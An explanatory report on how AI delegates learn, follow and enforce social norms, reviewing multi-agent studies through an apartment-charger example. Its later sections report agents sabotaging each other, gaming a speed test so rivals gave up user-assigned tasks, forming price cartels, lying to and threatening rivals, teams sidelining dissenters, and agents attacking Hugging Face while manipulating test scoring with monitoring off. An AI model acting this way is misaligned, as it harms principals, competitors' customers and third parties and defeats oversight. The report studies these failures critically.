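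In a further test, three learners started without any norms and watched each other. They came to agree on a shared set of rules, although nobody punished anyone. Many of the rules were useless, such as the ban on moving while facing east, which emerged in roughly six of the 13 runs. (The results table gives this as 0.46 per cent, which is impossible with 13 runs, so the figure is presumably a fraction.) The designers had made the agents want to comply with whatever they believed the norms to be, useful or not.

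Agents in the orchard collected more apples, and fewer fields dried out, when the experienced agents followed all five norms than when they followed none. The benefit came largely from cleaning the river, while some of the limits on picking apples had little effect. This is a reason to want agents that can learn good norms, but the learner cannot tell good norms from bad ones.

### Learning what the group punishes

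*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses punishment as evidence of a group's norms. In an imagined example, drivers and self-driving cars honk at one another, and every honk goes into a database that all the cars can read. Whenever one agent could punish another, the database records the situation and whether the agent punished. A punishment counts as disapproval and its absence as approval.

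Each agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict from these records whether the group would punish what it sees. The agent also receives an artificial reward for punishing in line with the prediction:

- +α if it punishes something that the classifier expects the group to punish
- −β if it punishes anything else
- 0 if it doesn't punish.

In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent that punished at random would lose reward overall unless the group disapproved of at least two thirds of its targets. The agents learn to comply because punishment makes them lose time and points. A first hit from another agent's beam freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

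Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more common it is, so everybody gains if the group settles on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All would rather eat than plant. In the other game, a group must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and each agent would rather leave the cleaning to the rest.

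Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of the same learning agents without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. In the berry game, the most common colour grew to make up more than half the berries on average. Agents with the classifier used the beam about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, but they aimed it more consistently at agents that shirked or planted the wrong colour.

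The improvement depended a good deal on luck. The classifier magnifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to appear early on, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to a bandwagon. In some runs the agents settled on blue berries, which none of them preferred, and then punished each other for planting anything else.

The design also depends on sanctions being public. When each agent learned only from the punishments it had seen, the group still did better than without a classifier, but not as well as with the full record. Ana's delegate would usually have only a partial record, since it would see the notes on her own windscreen and perhaps a few others.

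A rule with no direct benefit may still help agents learn to enforce and follow useful rules. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) describes simulated foragers that had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. They learned this better when other agents punished anyone who ate it, and they earned even more reward when the designers added a taboo on a harmless berry. The extra taboo gave them more practice at enforcement, and agents learned to comply once others had learned to enforce. The designers chose both taboos in advance, so the result doesn't show that any pointless rule a group happens to adopt will help. The orchard's ban on moving while facing east couldn't help in this way, because no agent there was learning to punish.

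### Whose word counts

Several people may announce rules for the same building. The chair of the association says that a red tag reserves the charger, the landlord announces through an app that only bookings count, and a resident posts his own rules in the group chat. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) designed a component that language-model agents use to work out which source the group treats as authoritative. The work builds on a theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which institutions such as chiefs and courts tell ordinary people what to punish, so that they all punish the same things.

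Before it acts, the agent considers whether the community and each institution would criticise the action. It gives each institution a weight, which it lowers when the institution's verdict differs from the community's. Suppose Ana's delegate starts with equal weights for the chair, the app and the resident, and halves a weight after each mismatch. If the neighbours' complaints match the chair's rule three times and contradict the app and the resident each time, the chair ends up with 80 per cent of the total weight. The delegate can then rely on the chair for questions the neighbours have never faced, which neither of the previous methods would allow.

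Sarkar and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in an imaginary farming village called Skymeadow, where chieftains announce which fruit to pick. In one experiment, the only chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but the other villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed her. An agent with the module largely stopped picking apples once there were five other villagers, while an agent without it kept picking many. With only one other villager, even the agent with the module often obeyed the chieftain, which is reasonable in such a small community. In another experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module obeyed that chieftain at least 90 per cent of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on her fruit.

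One transcript shows why an agent should not rely on what people say about their norms. Four villagers reject the chieftain's call for apples and remind each other that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, but then all four pick bananas. An agent that took the speeches literally would have picked something else and drawn criticism.

The other villagers followed fixed programs, so the experiments test whether an agent can fit into a group whose behavior is already set. Each trial ran only three times. Sarkar and colleagues also say that the module improves the group's welfare. They told the agents that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit, but they did not model the harvest, so the welfare benefit remains an assumption.

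### Crossing the road with a stranger

Some norms govern encounters that last a few seconds, which leaves an agent little time to think. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a pedestrian and a car approaching the same crossing. In the study, 96 people played a simple computer version, which produced 3,456 encounters between humans. Each player could only speed up, slow down or keep going.

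Each player began each game with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 ran out. Whoever crossed first gained 50. If they collided, the car scored −100 and the pedestrian −150, whatever they had done before. Two players could therefore earn at most 150 together, while a crash gave them a combined score of −250. The average is very sensitive to crashes as a result, and a pair that earned 120 points in each of nine games and crashed in the tenth would average 83.

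Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the players' combined score and drew three principles from what the successful ones had in common.

- **Outcome predictability.** In good encounters, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers trained a network to predict the chances of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first or collision) and measured the uncertainty in bits. Three equally likely outcomes give 1.58 bits, while chances of 90, 5 and 5 per cent give 0.57.
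- **Value alignment.** One player pushes ahead and the other gives way. An angle measures each player's attitude, from 0° for purely selfish to 90° for purely generous, and in good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed tends to go first, and so does the car, which has less to lose in a crash.

They wrote these principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions and had the network play against 24 new people, who believed they were playing each other. Together, the agent and its human partner scored nearly four times as much as with the basic instructions, and 43 per cent more than two humans did. The agent's own score was 24 per cent above the human average, and its partners averaged 68.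 The other figures in the table are approximate, derived from these and similar comparisons in the paper.

| Who the person played against | That player's score | The person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with basic instructions | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Agent told to predict the other player first | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Agent told to fear collisions | 47 | 60 | 107 |
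| Agent with the three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |

The fourfold figure mostly reflects how badly the agent played with the basic instructions. An agent that was only averse to crashing beat human pairs by a wide margin, and the three principles added another 12 per cent to its total. The principles also helped the other player more than the agent. That is welcome on a road, but it would matter to someone choosing an agent to bargain on their behalf.

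The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the principles either, because the model that received them also received running figures for uncertainty and both players' attitudes, which the other versions did not. The researchers, not the agent, inferred the norms from the data and spelled them out. The study is therefore better evidence that stating unwritten norms helps than that agents can discover them.

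Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn the same skill by copying people. They trained four networks on the recorded human games, using only the best encounters for one and progressively wider selections for the others. In games between agents, none matched the agent with the principles. The network trained only on the best encounters did worst of the four, probably because its data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

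### Mistaking the common for the required

A learner can easily mistake a regularity for a norm, as the false rules in the orchard show. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that learners often came to believe in a ban on moving when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. Nobody was following such a rule, but the learners never saw anyone break it because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. Ana's delegate could likewise conclude that residents must not charge during a power cut, because it never sees anyone do so.

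The learner can also miss a norm that exists. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners, but often failed because they had to chase them around the orchard. After 300 steps, the learner was only 40 per cent confident that the duty existed. A person would have inferred the duty from seeing a farmer run after a cleaner.

Sanctions don't fully solve this problem, because people also punish for selfish reasons. A driver may honk to warn someone, or because he is in a hurry. In the berry game, agents could use the beam to drive a rival away from food, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norm" their classifiers learned may have been roughly to punish anyone who competes for a berry. If Ben left a cross note whenever Ana got to the charger before him, her delegate might mistake his annoyance for a rule of the building.

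Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that learners should recognise both duties that people try and fail to fulfil and prohibitions that they obey by accident. They also suggest judging rules in combination. Their learner assessed each rule as if it were the only one, so evidence for a real rule also counted towards every similar candidate rule. A learner that compared whole sets of rules could drop the similar ones when one rule already explained the behaviour.

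A delegate in a real building has an easier option. It can ask, "Do I have to leave the charger free when there's a red tag on it?" and learn in seconds what might take weeks of watching. Asking works less well for norms that people follow but can't state, as at the crossing. The best evidence for those norms comes from occasions when following the supposed rule would go against someone's self-interest. A delegate should give those occasions far more weight than the many evenings when nobody wanted the charger anyway.

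### Learning an unjust norm

A learner can also identify a group's expectations correctly and still learn an unfair norm. Suppose the flat owners in the building leave notes when a tenant takes a tagged charger but not when another owner does. A classifier trained on this behaviour would correctly predict that tenants who take tagged chargers get notes. An agent rewarded for punishing as the group does would then start leaving notes on Chloe's windscreen. Because the method counts the absence of punishment as approval, it would also count the owners' tolerance of each other as evidence that owners may take tagged chargers.

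Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for social scientists modeling real societies, which have plenty of such norms, but it is clearly a drawback in a product. In the crossing study, cars went first more often than pedestrians even from equal starting positions. The researchers turned this pattern into an instruction that cars may be assertive and pedestrians should yield, because a crash is worse for the pedestrian. The instruction raised the scores, but as a rule for streets it would give priority to whoever can do the most damage.

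None of these learning methods can detect the problem, because they all take the group's conduct as the standard. People have to detect it, and for that they need to see what the agent has learned. This is a strong argument for learning explicit rules, since Ana can read "tenants must not use a tagged charger" and object to it, which she couldn't do with the weights of a neural network. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make the related point that people would find it hard to discuss or argue about norms that had no language-like structure.

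A developer can test a classifier whose rules can't be read by showing it the same act done by different people. If its prediction changes when a car belongs to a tenant instead of an owner, the developer should find out why. The reason may be innocent, as when only the cleaner has a duty to clean. If the norm turns out to be unfair, observation can't settle whether the delegate should follow it.

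### When agents learn mainly from each other

As more residents hand the charger over to delegates, new delegates will see more of other delegates' behavior and less of the residents'. Duties could then be forgotten, as they were in the orchard. If each generation of delegates performed a duty four fifths as often as the one it learned from, the fifth generation after the residents would perform it about a third as often as the residents did. This could happen without anyone deciding to abandon the duty, and the residents might not notice because they would no longer be managing the charger.

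New rules could arise just as quietly. Suppose Ben's delegate tries out rules at random, as some of the orchard agents did, and one Tuesday it follows a ban on Tuesday charging that it considers only 5 per cent likely to exist. Ana's delegate sees it leave a free charger alone although Ben's battery is low. By the same arithmetic as with Dev, Ana's delegate raises its own belief in the ban from 5 to 51 per cent, so it follows the ban on about half of the following Tuesdays. Ben's delegate then counts that as evidence for the ban. The charger may soon stand idle every Tuesday because of a rule that no resident has heard of.

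The mistake here is assuming that others know the rules for certain. This assumption does little harm when a newcomer watches long-standing residents, but it is false when the newcomer watches other newcomers who are guessing. Delegates could reduce the risk by identifying themselves to each other and giving another delegate's conduct much less weight than a person's. They could also finish any duty they start, which would remove one cause of the forgetting in the orchard.

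Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could read documents and set a delegate's initial probability for each rule. If the association's newsletter had mentioned the red tag and the delegate had therefore started at 0.5 instead of 0.05, Dev's restraint alone would have raised the probability to 0.95. A ban on Tuesday charging, which no document mentions, could start far lower than 0.05.

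Vinitsky and colleagues simply stopped training their classifiers after 50 million steps. In the cleaning game, groups whose classifiers kept learning did very well at first and then lost much of their gains. The researchers couldn't establish why. One possibility is that once everybody stops doing something wrong, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as wrong, so the behaviour returns. Freezing the classifiers prevented the decline, and their predictions stayed fairly accurate for the rest of the training. But a delegate with a frozen classifier can't adapt when people change their minds. If the residents replaced the red tag with a message in the group chat, the delegate would still leave the charger free whenever somebody had forgotten to take down an old tag.

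## Keeping norms in force among agents

A delegate can know exactly what a norm requires and still break it when doing so is advantageous. The agents in the orchard complied because their designers had made them want to follow whatever rules they believed in. Ana's delegate works for Ana, so if it can book Chloe's nights without consequences, understanding the rule won't stop it. Where a booking system can't block the breach, someone has to notice it and respond, and both take effort.

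### A fine and the chance of paying it

Chloe's six charger nights a month are worth 16 points to Ana. Suppose the association fines a resident 40 points whenever it finds that her delegate has taken those nights. A purely self-interested delegate compares the 16 points with the expected fine, which is 40 points times the chance that the association finds out.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Ana's expected gain from taking the nights |
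|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 12 | +4 |

At a detection chance of 0.3, the association would need a fine of more than 53 points. Raising the fine takes fewer resources than watching the charger, but it makes mistakes more serious. If the association sometimes fines residents who did nothing wrong, complying also carries a risk of being fined, and only the difference between that risk and the chance of being fined for a breach deters anyone. With a fine of 40 and a detection chance of 0.5, the deterrent disappears once an innocent resident has a 10 per cent chance of a fine. If a long commute makes the charger worth 120 points to Ana, Chloe's nights are worth 24 to her, and the association has to catch more than six breaches in ten.

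A fine deters a delegate only if the delegate takes it into account. A developer who scored delegates only on the nights they win would produce one that takes Chloe's nights and leaves Ana to pay the fine. The association also has to decide who receives the money. Paying it to Chloe would compensate her, but it would also give her a reason to report breaches that never happened.

### Who pays for punishment

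Suppose only Ben's delegate can see that Chloe's nights are gone. If it reported Ana, Ben would lose, say, three points from the bad feeling between neighbours and gain nothing, because the nights would go back to Chloe. A delegate loyal to Ben therefore keeps quiet, and the chance of detection and the expected fine both fall to zero. The association could fine Ben for his silence, but only if someone noticed and reported it. Economists call this a second-order dilemma. Everyone benefits when others enforce a norm, but each would rather leave the enforcement to someone else.

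Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a game that poses this problem. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. Agents choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

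An agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping all of its own, so the others would have to spend six between them on punishing it to make this unprofitable. If the agent then started contributing, each of the others would gain about 4.6 tokens a round. The punishment would be worthwhile for the group, but each member would do better if the others paid for it.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
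|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Full cooperation would yield 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding would yield 40. The o3-mini agents contributed a fair amount but still ended up with less than if nobody had contributed, because their punishments destroyed more tokens than the common pool had produced. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the punished agent. Enforcing a norm can therefore leave a group worse off than having no norm.

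GPT-4o and Llama did better while punishing almost no one. But none of their agents were free riders by the study's definition, so the results don't show whether these models would give something up to enforce a norm against a determined free rider. All of the models tested are now old.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Parties who will meet again can punish each other by withdrawing cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with others, using six models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. Without any of these arrangements, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

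| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | strangers play once | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | partners change, and agents also see how their partner's past partners had behaved | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | partners change, and agents see their partner's recent rounds | 32% |
| Repetition | the same agents keep playing | 59% |
| Mediator | agents may let a program act for them, and its moves depend on who else has done so | 70% |
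| Contract | agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If each player stops cooperating for good once the other defects, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points. A player who defects from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 7.

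Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table can in principle sustain full cooperation, although their strongest result for reputation requires the longer record. With the short record, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who sees only the refusal. An agent that cooperates with everyone looks good even though it leaves the punishing to others. The longer record should help agents tell these cases apart, but the models cooperated less when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this is because the models handle long histories badly.

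Repeated dealings could keep Ana and Ben honest with each other, but they do little for Chloe, who has no delegate and nothing to offer Ana's. She would need Ben's delegate to refuse good trades with Ana's delegate because of how it treated her, and Ben would lose the benefit of those trades. The record would also have to be tied to Ana herself, since she could replace a delegate that had a bad reputation.

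### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract avoids the need for anyone to volunteer as punisher, because the parties agree in advance what each breach will cost. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, worked out how learning agents could use such agreements. One agent proposes a contract before play begins. It takes effect only if every other agent accepts, and otherwise they play the original game. The contract doesn't force anyone to do anything. It moves reward between the agents according to the state of the world and what they do:

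new reward to i = Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where θ₁ + … + θₙ = 0.

Here s is the state, a is the list of everyone's actions, Rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward and θᵢ is the amount the contract adds to or takes from that reward. These transfers sum to zero, so a contract creates no new reward. In the example below, the contract transfers 1.5 units of reward from a defector to the other player.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with it |
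|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| defects | cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| cooperates | defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects | defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

The contract changes each player's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players accept it because each can expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Voluntary gifts would not achieve this, since a selfish agent has no reason to give anything once the other has helped.

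The main theorem is that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) In the proof, the other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having no contract, so the proposer can get at most the total reward minus what the others would get without one. The proposer therefore does best by making the total as large as possible and keeping the whole improvement.

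This result needs strong assumptions. Every agent must see the full state, and only one agent may propose contracts. The contract must also be able to depend on everyone's actions, unless the next state always reveals who departed from the plan. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if several agents can propose contracts, the agents' total reward may fall short of the maximum, because an agent may steer the game to improve its position before the next offer. Their agents also cannot break a contract, since the transfer is part of their reward. Real parties can refuse to pay, so in practice someone outside the contract has to enforce payment.

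The theorem doesn't make the outcome fair either. Suppose there is no norm about Chloe, and the six nights are worth £16 to Ana and £30 to Chloe. If Chloe proposes the contract, she pays Ana about £16 and gains about £14. If Ana proposes it, she charges about £30 and Chloe gains almost nothing. Chloe gets the charger in both cases, but she has to buy what the association's norm would have given her. The theorem also leaves out the interests of anyone who is affected but can't sign the contract.

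Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and the contract pays for each piece of rubbish removed. In another, an ambulance pays the slower cars ahead to let it through. Standard training worked in simple games but tended to settle on poor contracts in harder ones. So the researchers first had agents practise under random contracts, then froze that behaviour and trained them to propose and accept contracts. In nearly all the complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run every agent. The exception was a two-agent game with so much food that there was hardly a dilemma.

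The researchers designed each menu of contracts by hand and left the agents a single number to choose. *CoopEval* had language models write the contracts and vote on them. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) adds that contracts prescribing actions can be harder to specify and enforce than those that only transfer rewards, which is a reason to prefer payments.

Language models also shared the benefits of contracts unevenly. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the gain it would have had from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent, though this estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers thought it was sometimes too nice. A group can therefore do well under contracts while one agent gives up much of its principal's share of the gain.

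### Agents that write their own laws

When no association exists, a group of agents may have to govern itself. The best-known early test of this with language models is GovSim, introduced by Piatti and colleagues in 2024. Agents playing fishermen alternate between choosing their catch and discussing it for up to 12 months, and the game ends early if the fish run out (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), all but a small fraction of the models in the original study failed to sustain the resource, mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their catch.

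In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let newer models make laws. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 fish, and the fish they leave double in number before the next round. Each agent needs seven fish a round, so together they need 35, and a full lake can supply 50. After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short programs. A checker runs each proposed law on a copy of the game and shows the voters what it would do. Laws that win a majority run automatically in every later round.

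When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving if agents could not make laws, compared with 30 of 40 if they could. Even this difference could be due to chance after Rehm's correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, no groups out of 40 lasted all 12 rounds without a starvation if they had no laws, and one of 40 did if agents could make them.

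The agents in the shrinking lake could still have saved most of the group by expelling someone early. They often proposed it, but across all the games they passed only 1.6 per cent of the laws whose preview named a victim. To find out why, Rehm took a law that agents had passed while its expulsion clause was dormant, so its preview named nobody. Rehm then put different versions of it to a vote. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen in some later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Agents also voted to protect themselves. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they turned out to expel another agent and 3 per cent when they expelled the proposer.

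The experiment is a warning about how agents choose rules. It provides little evidence about policing, because these laws enforced themselves. Agents might reject a proposal to take the charger from Chloe but pass a rule that "the newest resident gives way in a shortage", although both would take the same nights from the same person. When Rehm gave the groups a treasury of 100 units, 11 of 40 survived the shrinking lake, ten of them with all five members, because the agents voted to share it out. A building might likewise do better to pay for a second charger than to enforce a harsh rule about the only one.

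### Conflicting orders and truces

Agents may also meet where there is no rule for whose task comes first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at the start. The copies had four hours per run, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

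All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out. With Mythos 5, the most peaceable model, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, where the agents agreed to stop or settled the matter another way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Even the strongest models often locked the others out before making peace. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

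Some truces raise a different problem because the agents trade away instructions they have no authority to give up. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the programming languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the other agents gave up the tasks their users had set. If the three agents had worked for three different people, two of those people would have lost a decision that was theirs to make. A truce is better than sabotage, but a delegate in that position should stop and ask.

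### Cartels and copies

Cooperation is even less welcome when the parties are supposed to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight Claude agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices stayed, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

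A cartel relies on the same things that keep a useful norm in force: repeated dealing, a public record and a credible punishment. Suppose two sellers pay 10 per unit for a product and split 100 customers equally at a price of 14, so that each earns 200 a round. If one cuts its price to 13.90, it takes all the customers and earns 390 that round. But if the other sees the cut and sells at cost from then on, the first gives up the 200 it would have earned in every later round. These conditions make the high price stable, and customers keep paying it. Tewolde and colleagues therefore warn that their methods could help agents collude. Anyone who wants to strengthen cooperation in a market needs to ask first who is outside the agreement.

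Training affects how readily agents break norms. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes Claude agents that lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

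Agents built on the same model may also act alike without agreeing to. When Anthropic asked 30 copies to build a game together, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies all picked the same strategy and defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents flooded a limited job system they shared, and one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

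This kind of conformity weakens enforcement. If all the delegates in the building run on one model, they may all decide in the same week that Chloe's nights are worth taking, and perhaps none will think it worth reporting. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with different models from the ones they run on, ideally from a different model family.

### Teams that lose sight of a norm

Agents that work for the same principal toward a common goal can still drop a norm that each would keep alone. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) brought wider attention to a paper that first appeared in April. In that paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team built on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, each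 based on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company. In one of the other two, a software team had to recommend news articles from a collection that included fake ones. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

On average, the teams using Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans, and the most profitable loans charged more to people with weaker credit. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent called the idea predatory lending and proposed a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing.

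Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in the consulting tasks, which falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points on the original seven-point scale without them. Another language model did the grading, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72.

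Judging by the transcripts, the agents failed to follow the norm partly because a manager agent had split up the work. An agent that was searching the web or projecting revenue seldom considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents with a wider view of the plan objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later messages. People often exclude someone for breaking a norm, but these agents were excluded after trying to uphold one. Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

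| Tasks | Teams' ethics shortfall with Opus 4.1 | With Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in two kinds of task. It stayed the same in the third, where both improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT models, and changing the team's structure made little difference. Their main ethics score measures how well an answer follows Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which is narrower than ethics in general. The results show that a developer can't assume a team is safe because each member passed a test alone, though they don't show that teams are always worse.

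### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and were supposed to work separately. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to EconoTimes. The investigators linked the attack to the agents' efforts to understand or manipulate how the tests would score them. They called their findings preliminary.

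The agents cooperated well by the usual measures. They shared what they learned and worked towards a common aim, but their developer had not approved that aim and the company they attacked had no say in it. Anderson notes that one agent justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing the same. It treated common behaviour as permitted. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for these tests, so enforcement depended on agents that had no reason to provide it. Anderson cautions that agents may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much the group corrupted its members.

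According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to their willingness to defer to others. Training them to hold out against other agents is also risky, as the vending cartels showed. A delegate needs to cooperate with Ben's delegate on the charger but refuse when that delegate suggests dividing Chloe's nights between them. Scores for how well agents work together cannot distinguish cooperation from collusion, so developers also need tests in which the right response is to refuse and tell someone outside the group.

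## When a person's wishes conflict with a norm

A delegate can refuse another agent's scheme without letting down anyone it works for, but the decision is harder when breaking a norm would benefit its own principal. Suppose Ana's delegate drafts a deal that gives her the charger and gives Ben the bay on "weeknights", which the building's rules define as Sunday to Thursday. Ben's delegate accepts and adds that Ben will be glad to have his van off the street on Saturdays. It has evidently taken "weeknights" to mean every night. Ana's delegate can correct the mistake or let Ben sign.

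The two weekend nights are worth about 6 points to Ana and 17 to Ben. Ana told her delegate to get the best deal it could, and she never thought about a case like this. So the delegate has to work out what it owes Ben as well as Ana, and what it would owe someone like Chloe, who has no agent in the talks.

### Serving the principal within the law

On one view, the delegate owes Ana the outcome she prefers and owes everyone else only what the law requires. Ana authorized it to act for her and will have to live with the deal. Ben has his own delegate, so he would be better represented than Ana if hers looked after him too. Legislators, who answer to the public, also have a better claim to limit her choices than a software company acting on its moral opinions.

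The law may rule out more than this suggests. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. The court refused to hold them to it because the buyer must have realised the mistake. Ana's delegate might therefore get her an agreement for two nights that she couldn't enforce.

If Ana stays silent, Ben could find her car in the bay one Saturday and end the agreement, and she would lose the charger as well. Leaving Chloe's nights aside, the deal is worth 80 points to Ana with the correction and about 86 without it, so silence is better for her only if the chance of the agreement collapsing is below about one in fifteen. But by the same reasoning, silence is better for her when the other side is a stranger who will never find out, and that stranger needs protection more than Ben does.

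Ana's preferences may be the wrong target even for an agent that serves only her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about and shouldn't be the final goal. If the delegate asks Ana how many bay nights she wants, she will say as many as possible, but she may well say no if it asks whether she wants to get them by letting Ben sign something he has misread. Expected utility theory can't settle which answer should count, because it tests whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are acceptable.

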